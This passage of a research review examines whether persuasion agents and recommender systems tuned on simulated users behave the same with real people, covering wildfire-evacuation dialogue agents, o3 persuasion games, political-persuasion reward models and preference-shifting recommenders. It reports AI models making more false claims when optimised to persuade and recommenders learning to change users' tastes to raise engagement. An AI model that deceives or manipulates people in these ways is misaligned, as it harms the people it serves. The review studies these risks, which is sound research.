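The simple formula ignores the fact that every participant talked to all three versions. Comparing each person's own responses can reveal a difference that comparing group totals would miss, but it doesn't here. The counts for each character imply that at least five people agreed only with DiPS and at least three only with zero-shot. Even at those minimum numbers, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 73% of the time if the versions were equally persuasive.

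The evidence that DiPS and retrieval reversed order is somewhat better. DiPS trailed retrieval by 15 points in simulation and led by 17 with people, a shift of 31 points (interval about 2 to 61). This is the most favourable of several possible comparisons, and the interval only just excludes zero, so the study should be repeated with more people before anyone relies on the result.

The overall success rate was about 74% in both settings, but the two settings measured success differently. With people, success meant that the participant agreed to leave. In simulation, human annotators read each transcript and decided whether the resident would realistically go. A language model judging the same transcripts gave each version a success rate 10 to 13 points lower. The comparison also leaves out Michelle, the hardest resident to persuade, who does not appear in the human results. She was confident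 that her house could withstand the fire, and the totals for all ten simulated residents imply that she agreed to leave in only one of nine conversations.

### Residents who go off script

Even if the reversal was due to chance, the transcripts show that the simulated and human residents differed. The simulated residents were instructed to agree once the operator had addressed their listed concerns, and not to keep asking for details, while the human participants had no such rule. When participants behaved roughly as their character's script suggested, the systems succeeded 77% to 84% of the time. When participants made new demands or otherwise departed from the script, the success rate fell to between 47% and 60%.

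Ross needed a vehicle for passengers who used walkers and wheelchairs. In one conversation, the zero-shot operator told him that rescue units were overwhelmed and that he would have to evacuate on his own, and kept repeating this until the call ran out of turns. Human operators in the earlier exercise had persuaded Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, usually by promising him a van. The three automated versions together persuaded him in 9 of 18. The comparison is not randomised, and trained experimenters played Ross in the earlier exercise, so some of the difference may come from how they played him.

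The researchers then revised the simulation. The new Ross would agree only to a concrete transport plan, and the new Bob wanted the risk of staying weighed against what he would lose by leaving work. They also simplified the instructions for the language-model judge and gave DiPS a written description of each style along with the sample replies. In the new simulation, DiPS succeeded in 92% of conversations, zero-shot in 88% and retrieval in 78%, the same order as in the pooled human results.

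The researchers had already seen the human results when they revised the simulator, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. We can only say the simulator has improved if it predicts the results of a new human trial. The lead is also only two conversations out of 50.

One of the researchers' follow-up tests also undermines the idea that better residents put DiPS on top. They ran DiPS in the revised simulation without the new style descriptions, which made it much more like the version that people had met. It succeeded in 80% or 84% of conversations (the published tables disagree), both below zero-shot's 88%. The revised residents therefore did not reproduce the human ranking for a system close to the one people had tested, and DiPS came first only after its own prompt had changed too.

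The revised simulation predicts one effect large enough to test in a small study. When the operator kept to a style that did not suit the resident, success fell to 51%, which is 41 points below DiPS. If the gap is as large in real people, a study with 54 conversations per version would almost certainly show it. It would also test the method's central claim, that choosing the right style for the person is what matters.

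### Human judges and live customers

Some human evaluations don't test whether anyone is persuaded. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) developed agents that ask for charitable donations and tested them on simulated donors. Human annotators then compared replies and picked the more persuasive one. Their choices show which replies they thought would persuade someone else, not whether the replies would lead a real person to donate. The researchers at first told the simulated donors to resist, but dropped the instruction because the donors became repetitive. This also removed some of the resistance that a persuasive agent most needs to handle.

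The sales world offers a test with real decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MADS*, developed a method at the Chinese technology company Baidu in which a sales agent talks to simulated customers, another program analyses the conversations and improves the agent's instructions, and the resulting dialogues become training data. To make the customers more varied, the researchers gave some of them a zodiac sign or a Myers-Briggs personality type, a popular classification of people into 16 types. They measured variety by tracking how customers moved among 16 attitudes and calculating the entropy of those movements:

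H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of moving from a given attitude to each possible next one. H is zero if the next attitude is always the same, and it reaches 2.77 if all 16 are equally likely. Adding zodiac signs raised the average from 1.30 to 1.76, and adding personality types raised it to 1.81. The customers had become less predictable, which is useful for training, but the measure doesn't show whether they behaved more like real customers. A simulator that chose attitudes at random would score highest of all.

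The researchers used the method to train a voice model to sell insurance, and Baidu's live conversion rate rose from 1.83% to 2.24%, or about four more conversions per 1,000 customers. This result is more relevant than a role-play because the customers were making real commercial choices. But the older system was a text agent connected to a separate speech generator, while the new one processed speech directly, so customers may have responded to a more natural voice or faster replies. A comparison with a copy of the voice model without this training would control for those differences.

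### Influence that a simulator misses

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* provides the clearest example of a strategy looking weaker in simulation than it is, the opposite of what developers usually worry about. The researchers designed a persuasion game to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and wants. They had OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders play it against both the rational bot and people.

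In each game, the target chooses among three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows every fact and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only some of the facts and initially prefers C. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose A, but learning all of them would lead it to choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold the ones that would make B the best choice.

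Persuaders who reveal facts at random rarely win. If they draw n facts, possibly with repeats, their chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance that neither of the two damaging facts comes up. The term in brackets is the chance that both helpful facts come up, given that the damaging ones don't. A larger draw is more likely to include both helpful facts, but also more likely to include a damaging one, so P peaks at about 7.5% with six draws.

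In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to find out by asking. The rational bot, which only relevant facts could persuade, answered such questions truthfully but volunteered no information. The success rates were as follows.

| Persuader and condition | Rational bot | People with assigned values | People with their own values |
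|---|---|---|---|
| o3, hidden | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| o3, revealed | 65% | 66% | 94% |
| Human, hidden | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| Human, revealed | 22% | 35% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the target's state of mind, it did no better than chance against the bot, and human persuaders did much better. It succeeded in about half of these games when the targets were people. o3 scored higher than human persuaders in every comparison with human targets, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values.

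Anyone who had tested o3's persuasiveness on the bot would have concluded that o3 was harmless unless it already knew its target well. The researchers worked out how the bot would have responded to the facts in each conversation with a person. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time, whereas 51% of people chose o3's proposal. Some language models that play the target are instead too easy to persuade and yield to unsupported assertions.

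The gap partly reflects differences between how people and the bot chose, so it does not mean that o3 tricked half of its targets. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its original choice, while people could switch to the one the persuader preferred without losing anything. Ties like this accounted for about 20% of games with assigned values. In another 19%, the person ended up with a better proposal than the bot would have chosen. People almost never did worse than the bot. They also volunteered information about what they knew and wanted, so a persuader had less need to ask.

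When people used their own values, persuaders could also try to change those values, which the bot's design made impossible. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls can hide problems. Across both conditions, o3 succeeded with these people 66% of the time, but would have succeeded only 12% of the time against the bot. The gap could reflect a change in values, but an inaccurate survey would produce the same kind of gap. The researchers inferred each person's values from a short survey before the game and did not repeat it afterwards. The games therefore provide good evidence about people's choices but only indirect evidence about their preferences.

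The human samples were also small and selective. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values, and 224 of 422 with participants' own values, because the target's first choice did not match the values in use. The 94% success rate comes from 18 games. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, o3 still had an advantage over human persuaders in the revealed condition, but its improvement from the hidden to the revealed condition among people with their own values did not hold up.

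The record of moves suggests why the bot was a poor guide to o3's influence. In hidden games against the bot, o3 stated 5.3 facts on average, about twice as many as human persuaders, and asked fewer questions. Stating many facts is a bad strategy against the bot because the wrong fact will turn it away. With human targets who had assigned values, o3 asked even fewer questions, about one every two or three games, and still stated more than four facts per game. A policy trained against the rational bot would learn to question its target carefully and reveal very little. Nothing in that training would teach it that stating many facts may work on people.

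### Learning from human conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment without simulated listeners, and its main finding also concerned volume of information. In the experiment, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between these participants and a control group.

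They used 56,283 of the early conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how persuasive a reply will be given the conversation so far. In the later experiments, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Like the user models in the decision games, the reward model learned from human responses and then guided a system that talked to new people. It only had to compare possible replies to what a real person had just said, whereas a full simulated user has to write the person's side of the conversation.

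Selecting replies in this way made two open-weight Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive, a gain of about a third over the 7.3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues reported without the reward model. The smaller model, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 gained an average of only 0.63 points on top of 9.8, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suggest that these models' draft replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

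The retained effect cannot be calculated because the study had no simulated listener, but the result does show that a model of human responses can improve persuasion on people who did not supply its data. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of two or three points, which would have been too small to detect in the wildfire study.

The design probably also limited the damage from the reward model's errors. Choosing the best of 12 or 20 ordinary drafts keeps the system close to replies it would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can drift towards replies that the reward model scores too highly. That makes the method safer to rely on, but the system can't discover a strategy that takes several turns to work unless each step already scores well with the reward model.

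The researchers also trained the Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This worked less well, adding only 0.26 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, so the chatbot's side may contain nothing worth copying. The reward model had to predict results for unsuccessful conversations too, so it could learn from the contrast.

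Tailoring also made little difference. Giving the chatbots information about a participant, such as their initial opinion, age or party, added 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method. This casts some doubt on DiPS's premise that persuasion depends on fitting the approach to the individual, though the two tasks differ. An operator who fails to notice that a stranded driver needs a van will probably fail to persuade them, whereas someone with a mild opinion about transport policy may respond to much the same facts as everyone else.

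The researchers also randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight approaches in each conversation. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their personal experiences both did worse than the plain instruction, although both had support in earlier persuasion research. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims.

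When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. With the reward model, the Llama models made about one more claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. In one experiment, instructing GPT-4.5 to supply facts cut its share of accurate claims from 70% to 56%. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had found a related problem in models trained on human approval. In the political conversations, though, the false claims seem to have been a by-product of making the models more persuasive, not the reason they persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

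These ratings measure stated beliefs, not choices like those in the evacuation and proposal games. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. That experiment took place before the reward model existed, so its follow-up can't show whether the extra 2.32 points would also last. Participants were also paid, and they talked for nine minutes on average. A chatbot that persuades by presenting many facts needs people to stay that long, and the researchers doubt that many would do so unpaid.

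## How do recommender policies trained on simulated users perform with live users?

A recommender system ranks products, songs or videos for each person. Its users can leave at any point, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' paid participants. Companies have developed recommender policies on simulated users and then released them to customers who spend their own time and money. In the published live tests, these policies mostly did about as well as the systems they were tested against, or a few per cent better. The tests mainly measured clicks, purchases and completed songs, not preferences.

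### From logs to a live test

A company fits a user model to its logs of what the system showed each user and what the user did next, then trains a policy on that model. Engineers then give the frozen policy to a random share of users, while the rest keep the existing system or receive another policy. This last step is both an A/B test and a replay test.

Training a policy directly on customers would be slow, and they would get poor recommendations while it learned. A live test usually takes several weeks to collect enough data, according to *Toward Simulating Environments in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (2019). Live studies have also often had very few users. *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021), a survey, lists studies with 5, 13, 47, 469 and 500 users, along with an early two-year trial at an online bookshop that reached 5,000 to 6,000 people a day.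 A study with 500 people has little chance of detecting a gain of 1% or 2%, which is roughly what Google and Alibaba later reported.

### Virtual Taobao

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built Virtual-Taobao, a simulated version of Alibaba's online marketplace Taobao, to train the marketplace's search engine. When a customer sends a request, the engine chooses a list of numbers that determines how it ranks the products. The customer then buys something, turns the page or leaves. The engine scores 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

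To collect data, the researchers let a random policy rank products for a share of real customers and recorded about 400 million interactions. Random rankings serve the same purpose as the random repayments in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game. (They also make it easier to estimate a new policy's results by reweighting the logs.)

The researchers needed simulated customers as well as simulated choices. They trained one network to invent customers, each with a search request, and a second to tell the invented customers from real ones. The first network improves by fooling the second. In its usual form, this method kept producing the most common kinds of customer, so Shi and colleagues changed what the first network tries to maximise to

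D + H − KL

where D is the second network's rating of how real the customer looks, H is the entropy of the customer types, the same measure of variety that Baidu's researchers used, and KL measures how far the mix of types departs from the real one.

The researchers used a similar contest between networks to produce the customers' behaviour. One network learned to act as the customer, another imitated the search engine, and a third tried to distinguish their sessions from recorded ones. The researchers trained the customer and engine networks together, aiming to keep the simulated customers realistic when the engine changed. As a check, they trained a policy on a simulator built from one day's data and tried it on simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random ranking shrank with time. A policy trained on a simpler simulator, which copied recorded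 choices directly, lost its advantage faster and did worse than random ranking after a month.

Shi and colleagues also found that a powerful learning algorithm can do well in Virtual Taobao and poorly on the real site. The simulator was most accurate for policies that resembled the historical one, but such policies offer little improvement. The researchers wanted to keep the new policy fairly close to familiar ground, and they assumed that engineers would not usually have the historical policy to compare it with. They noticed, however, that most recorded actions had a small norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the list. They therefore reduced the reward for larger actions:

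r′ = r ÷ (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the norm of the action, μ is the norm above which the penalty applies, and ρ sets how steep it is. Shi and colleagues used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so a sale counts in full after an action of norm 0.01 or less, but only half after an action of norm 1.01. The policy can still take the larger action, but that action must double the chance of a sale to give the same expected reward. On the real site, the policy trained with the penalty consistently produced more sales than the one trained without it. The penalty is still a crude safeguard, because even a small action can be one that the engine never used.

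The main live tests compared the search engine trained in Virtual Taobao with two engines trained directly on the logs. Both of those imitated rankings that had preceded purchases, and one was also trained to avoid rankings that had not led to a sale. Customers made a purchase on 10.1% of result pages with the simulator-trained engine, against 9.6% and 9.8% with the other two. Revenue rose by more than 2%. Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. The result suggests that training in a simulator can make better use of a set of logs than simple imitation does. But neither of the other engines was Taobao's regular search engine, so the tests don't show whether customers bought more than they would have with that one.

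### Spotify's playlist agent

*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained to choose and order songs at Spotify. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to fill a 30-song playlist from 1,000 candidates, so the policy picks one song at a time, and a user model predicts the user's response to each song before the next pick.

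The researchers fitted the user model to listening sessions in which they had shuffled the songs at random, which made a song's position independent of its predicted appeal. In an ordinary playlist, songs with high predicted appeal may come first, and a model could confuse a song's appeal with the advantage of its position. The user model predicts whether a user will finish a song, skip it, or listen for longer than a set time.

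The policy, which the researchers call the agent, estimates the long-run value of each candidate song a in the current situation s as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the predicted probability that the user finishes the song, s′ is the situation afterwards, a′ is any song the agent could pick next, and γ sets how much later songs count. The agent picks the song with the highest Q. Because its network takes in the features of each song, it can also score songs that it never met in training.

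Spotify built two user models. The more accurate one accounted for the order of songs and the user's earlier responses, but it made the agent much harder to train, so the researchers used a simpler model that predicted the response to each song separately. With that model, no strategy can beat sorting the songs by their predicted chance of completion. On a public dataset, where each policy had to order 15 songs, the sorted list averaged 2.46 predicted completions, the agent's list 1.94 and a random list 0.98. Because the agent had nothing to gain from planning ahead, the Spotify trial is a weak test of influence strategies that unfold over several steps, such as the early generosity of Dezfouli and colleagues' trustee.

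*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an old worry about simulation, that a good simulator requires an understanding of users as complex as the recommender itself. The sorted list is relevant here because Spotify's user model could serve as the recommender, which raises the question of what the agent added.

The live test lasted a week and covered 2 million users and 4 million sessions. Tomasi and colleagues randomly assigned users to Spotify's existing playlist generator, the agent, the sorted list, a ranking by similarity to the user's tastes, or a random order. Users with the agent completed 10.17% more songs per session than those with the existing generator, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26.79% fewer to 47.13% more. Users with the sorted list completed 2.9% fewer than those with the existing generator, with an interval from 39.38% fewer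 to 33.59% more.

This result is weak evidence that the policy trained in simulation performs as well as the existing system, because the interval is compatible with losing a quarter of all completed songs or gaining almost half. Showing that two systems perform equally well requires an interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. Tomasi and colleagues had set out to show no statistically significant difference, and they treat the result as validation of their approach. The paper does not explain why the intervals are so wide with 2 million users.

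The paper also reports that simulator scores correlated strongly with live results. For this comparison, the researchers sensibly used a more accurate user model than the one the agent had trained on. In both settings, the random order did worst, the similarity ranking came next, and the agent and the sorted list were close together at the top. But the comparison covers only four policies, and random guessing would place the bottom two correctly one time in twelve. The researchers also rescaled the simulated scores to run from 0 to 1, so the scores can't be used to calculate how much of the simulated effect was retained with live users. The results do suggest that the simulator can be used to distinguish an informed playlist from a random one. Tomasi and colleagues predicted that an agent trained on the more accurate model would do better still with real listeners, but they did not test it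 live.

### Google's forecast for new users

Google has used simulated users mainly to forecast how a new policy will perform and to choose between versions of it. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov et al., 2024) studied the screen where new YouTube Music users select artists they like. The policy decides which artists to show next. Each user goes through this process only once, so someone who gets a bad experimental policy can't be given a better one later.

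Hsu and colleagues built the user model in two parts. One generates a person's tastes, based on the artists that earlier users listened to most in the weeks after they joined. The other predicts, for each artist on the screen, whether a person with those tastes will select it and whether they will continue. They connected these simulated users to the real YouTube Music software, with the same screens and ranking systems that customers use.

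They then tested a new policy that favoured artists the user was likely to select. The table shows the change from the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live test | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

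Using the results after launch, the retained effect is 0.86 (1.17 ÷ 1.36) for selections and 0.76 for artists shown. On both measures, the simulation was closer to the post-launch results than the live test was, although the live test's intervals were wide enough to include them. The post-launch figures compare users before and after the change, so they depend on the assumption that new users behaved much the same in both periods.

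As with any simulation, the narrow intervals don't account for the possibility that the user model is wrong. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the good forecast partly to the new policy's similarity to the policies that supplied the data.

Hsu and colleagues next used the simulator to tune a policy that balanced artists the user would probably select against artists that would reveal more about the user's tastes. Of nine settings, the two most promising increased selections by 2.35% and 0.84% in simulation. The researchers tested both on live users, along with a third setting that had made almost no difference in simulation. Live selections changed by 0.79%, 0.75% and −0.12%, the same order as in simulation. However, the intervals around the live results overlapped heavily, and a random guess would order three policies correctly one time in six. For the number of artists shown,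 the simulated order was wrong. The simulator also predicted that this number would rise under all three settings, but it fell slightly under two of them.

### How well do current simulators predict live results?

Researchers now often use language models as simulated users. In *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues surveyed work on recommenders that involve language-model agents, and found that the share of papers using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. They list calibrating these simulators as an unresolved problem. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) presents such agents as a possible replacement for live A/B tests.

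In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), Bougie, Marconi and colleagues at Woven by Toyota, a technology subsidiary of the carmaker, gave each simulated user a daily schedule with places, moods and budgets, on the theory that people choose differently on a commute than at home. They compared simulated results with 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, measuring the number of pages users visited. Their simulator's results had a higher rank correlation with the real results than earlier simulators' did. *AlignUSER* (2026), an earlier simulator from the same group, had also outperformed the simulators it was compared with on 55 such tests.

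A rank correlation measures whether a simulator puts results in the right order, but not whether it predicts their size. The researchers also appear to have correlated levels of engagement, rather than the differences between the versions in each test. If so, a simulator could score well by predicting higher engagement in tests with keen users, even if it could not predict which version would perform best.

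Bougie and colleagues also used their simulator to choose a recommender's settings and then deployed them. On average, users viewed 58.9% of recommended items, compared with 52.1% for the baseline and 53.5% for settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure. That is a 13% relative improvement on the baseline, far larger than any gain Alibaba or Google reported. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or numbers of users for these averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

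*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding check by testing whether simulators reproduce the size of a known effect. A large Asian shopping platform had already compared two ranking policies in an A/B test, and the new policy had changed the click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times products appeared on screen). The researchers ran both policies on eight simulators, with 5,000 simulated users per policy, and divided the simulated change by the live change.

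This ratio is the inverse of the retained effect, so a value below 1 means that the effect was larger on real customers than in simulation. The best simulator, with a ratio of 0.713, predicted 71% of the change that occurred, so the real effect was 1.4 times the simulated one.

| Simulator | Simulated ÷ live | Live ÷ simulated (retained effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 0.004 | about 250 |
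| AlignUSER | 0.020 | about 50 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 | 6.2 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 | 5.2 |
| STA | 0.297 | 3.4 |
| OPTD | 0.713 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 | 0.63 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 | 0.46 |

All eight simulators got the direction of the effect right, but their estimates of its size differed by a factor of more than 500. The small, untrained Qwen model barely responded to the change of policy, while OpenAI's two general-purpose models responded too strongly. Zhao and colleagues divide the simulated effect by the live effect and measure error as the ratio's distance from 1, so an underestimate in the right direction can't have an error above 1. Qwen's error (0.996) is therefore lower than GPT-6-Luna's (1.154), although Qwen missed almost the whole effect and Luna roughly doubled it.

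The researchers built OPTD, the most accurate simulator, themselves. It learns from real shopping sessions, guided by a second model that sees a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session. Customer-R1 came closest to OPTD at predicting a real shopper's next action, scoring 0.411 on a standard accuracy measure against OPTD's 0.418, but it predicted only 19% of the policy's effect. A simulator can therefore be good at predicting the next action and still be poor at predicting the effect of a new policy.

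AlignUSER's ratio of 0.020 doesn't refute its success on the 55 earlier tests, because Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it on the small Qwen model and used it on a different kind of platform. The result does suggest that success on one service may not carry over to another. The choice of language model that plays the user can also matter within a single system. In *SimRec* (2026), replacing one model with another lowered the share of cases in which the right product came first by 1.66 percentage points, while a third model raised it.

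The table is based on one pair of policies and has no confidence intervals, so a different pair could produce a different ranking. Neither policy was trained on these simulators, so neither could have learned to exploit simulator artifacts. OPTD's 0.713 may not hold for a policy that has learned to do so.

### Which tests go unpublished?

Published studies report gains at Alibaba, Google, Baidu and Woven by Toyota, and an inconclusive result at Spotify. There appears to be no detailed published account of a simulator-trained recommender that clearly did worse than the existing system with real customers. Shi and colleagues' remark about policies that fail outside Virtual Taobao shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

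Publication bias, the tendency for successes to be published more often than failures, is probably part of the explanation. Researchers outside industry usually cannot run live tests, as *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) points out, so companies largely decide which results become public. They have little reason to publicize a failed product, and reporting one could reveal their commercial plans.

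Selection alone can create an apparent gain. Suppose a company tests 20 policies that make no difference, and each test has a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to improve results by about 1.9 points. A reader who sees only that result can't distinguish it from a real improvement of the same size. A second measurement on new users helps because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat. Google's figures after launch partly provide this check, and Hsu and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a live test with the opposite result.

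Simulators also introduce bias. A live test will expose the mistake if a simulator overrates a policy, but if it underrates one, the company may drop the policy and never learn that it would have worked. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) recommends treating failure in simulation as strong evidence against a recommender. That is reasonable for severe failures, but the persuasion games with o3 showed how badly a simulated listener can underestimate a strategy. Hsu and colleagues recommend running some policies live even though they look inferior in simulation, which is the only direct way to find out how often good policies fail there. The same tests would reveal harmful forms of manipulation that had looked ineffective in simulation.

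### Clicks, purchases and preferences

If a new ranking raises sales by 2%, the sales figures alone don't show why. Customers may have found what they already wanted more quickly, made impulse purchases they later regretted, or come to like products that the ranking kept showing them.

Spotify's measure has a similar problem. Tomasi and colleagues treat a completed song as a sign of satisfaction, but they also describe "lean-back" sessions in which people let most songs play. Someone cooking may finish a song they don't much care for because skipping it takes effort. At Google, a policy could raise the number of artists that new users select by showing them more famous ones. This might please them but reveal less about their individual tastes.

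Hsu and colleagues came closest to measuring preferences, since they inferred each user's "true" tastes from later listening. YouTube Music had already used the artists selected at the start to decide what to recommend, so the later listening partly reflects the recommender's influence. They expect this influence to fade as people search and explore for themselves, but they can't tell from their data how much remains.

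The simulators also gave the policies little opportunity to learn how to change users' preferences. In Virtual Taobao, a session ends when the customer buys something, and the engine's reward does not depend on what that customer wants next month. Google's simulated users have musical tastes that are set before the session and stay fixed throughout it. A policy trained this way could still change people's tastes by accident, but its training would neither reward nor detect the change.

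To look for lasting changes, the company could survey a random sample of users before and after a live test, as some experiments on social media feeds do for political attitudes. It could also return both groups to the same recommender when the test ends. If users of the new policy still chose differently from the other group several weeks later, the policy probably changed more than their immediate clicks, although habit or better knowledge of the catalogue could produce the same pattern.

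## Do live feed experiments find the attitude changes that simulations predict?

Several research teams have changed what people see in a social media feed and tested whether their political attitudes changed. Most of these experiments found no change. The others found effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally differ. Simulations have predicted that recommenders can change what users want and that a feed's rules can change how politically divided a network becomes. The experiments did not require the feeds to use a policy trained on simulated users, so they test the predicted mechanisms rather than a learned strategy.

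### A recommender that makes its users easier to please

A recommender rewarded for engagement can raise its score by learning what someone likes, or by changing what they like to something easier to supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which changing people's tastes raised the recommender's score.

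Each simulated user has a taste u, which points in some direction on a circle, and each item x has a direction too. Engagement is the product u·x, which is highest when the two directions match. The user picks an item from a list with a probability proportional to

P(x) × e^(β u·x)

where P(x) is how common that kind of item is in the list, and β sets how consistently the user picks the best match. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's taste, with one peak at 80° and a higher one at 270°. Users near a peak choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users' tastes also drift towards whatever they expect future lists to satisfy, an assumption adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Everyone started near 130°.

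The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long run. Total engagement was 5.71 with the short-sighted recommender and 7.49 with the long-run one. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the totals fell to 1.99 and −0.08, so by those tastes, users of the long-run recommender got almost nothing from what they were choosing. Another long-run recommender, which was also rewarded for satisfying users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by the original tastes.

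Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and that real users may change in other ways. The result shows what a long-run recommender can learn if users' tastes are as pliable as those in the simulation, but it doesn't show whether real users' tastes are that pliable.

The researchers also tried to forecast such shifts before release, using a user model fitted to simulated users' past choices. They added up scores based on users' current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. For a long-run recommender trained on the fitted model without the extra rewards, the forecast combined score was 7.17 and the true score was 3.36. With the extra rewards, the forecast was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The forecasts ranked the two correctly but roughly doubled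 the score of the first, manipulative recommender, probably in part because it had learned to exploit the model's errors.

### Simulated networks with different feeds

In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of 500 users instead of a single user. They gave the users the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Study, a large political survey, and had GPT-3.5 write their posts and comments for one simulated day in July 2020. They compared three feeds. The first ranked posts from followed accounts by likes and comments. The second ranked everyone's posts in the same way. The third, a "bridging" feed, ranked everyone's posts by the number of likes from the party opposed to the author's.

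The researchers measured contact between the parties with the E–I index:

(E − I) ÷ (E + I)

where E is the number of interactions across party lines and I the number within a party. A value of −1 means that all contact is within parties, and 1 means that it is all between them.

| Feed | Toxicity | E–I index, comments | Comments that cross party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, by engagement | 0.09 | −0.89 | about 6% |
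| All accounts, by engagement | 0.13 | −0.70 | 15% |
| All accounts, bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 | about 67% |

In Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, widening the feed produced more contact and more hostility, while the bridging feed produced far more contact and less hostility. They did not simulate attitude changes, so they predict only how people talk to one another. They also warn that language models tend to be more polite than real social media users, which could make bridging look easier than it is.

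In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let 500 simulated users build a network by choosing whom to follow. With no intervention, only about 8% of the links crossed party lines, and the most partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). The researchers then tested six changes, making each more extreme than a real platform would accept to find the most it could achieve.

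Most of the changes had little effect. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, cut the average follower count of the most-followed user from 203 to 56, but it left the network as politically segregated as before and strengthened the link between extremity and influence. Showing users more posts from the other party barely affected whom they followed. Promoting posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning weakened the link between extremity and influence, and moved the average E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74. That improvement in cross-party links is within the range of the five runs without any intervention, one of which also reached −0.74.

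### Reordering the posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most directly tests whether hostile posts change how people feel. Affective polarization is hostility towards the opposing party, rather than disagreement about policy. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the US who used X (formerly Twitter) completed the ten-day study.

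The researchers worked without X's help by having participants install a browser extension, which can change web pages before the user sees them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes the method. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. One program picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order. This process added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. Control participants had the same delay but saw the feed in its original order.

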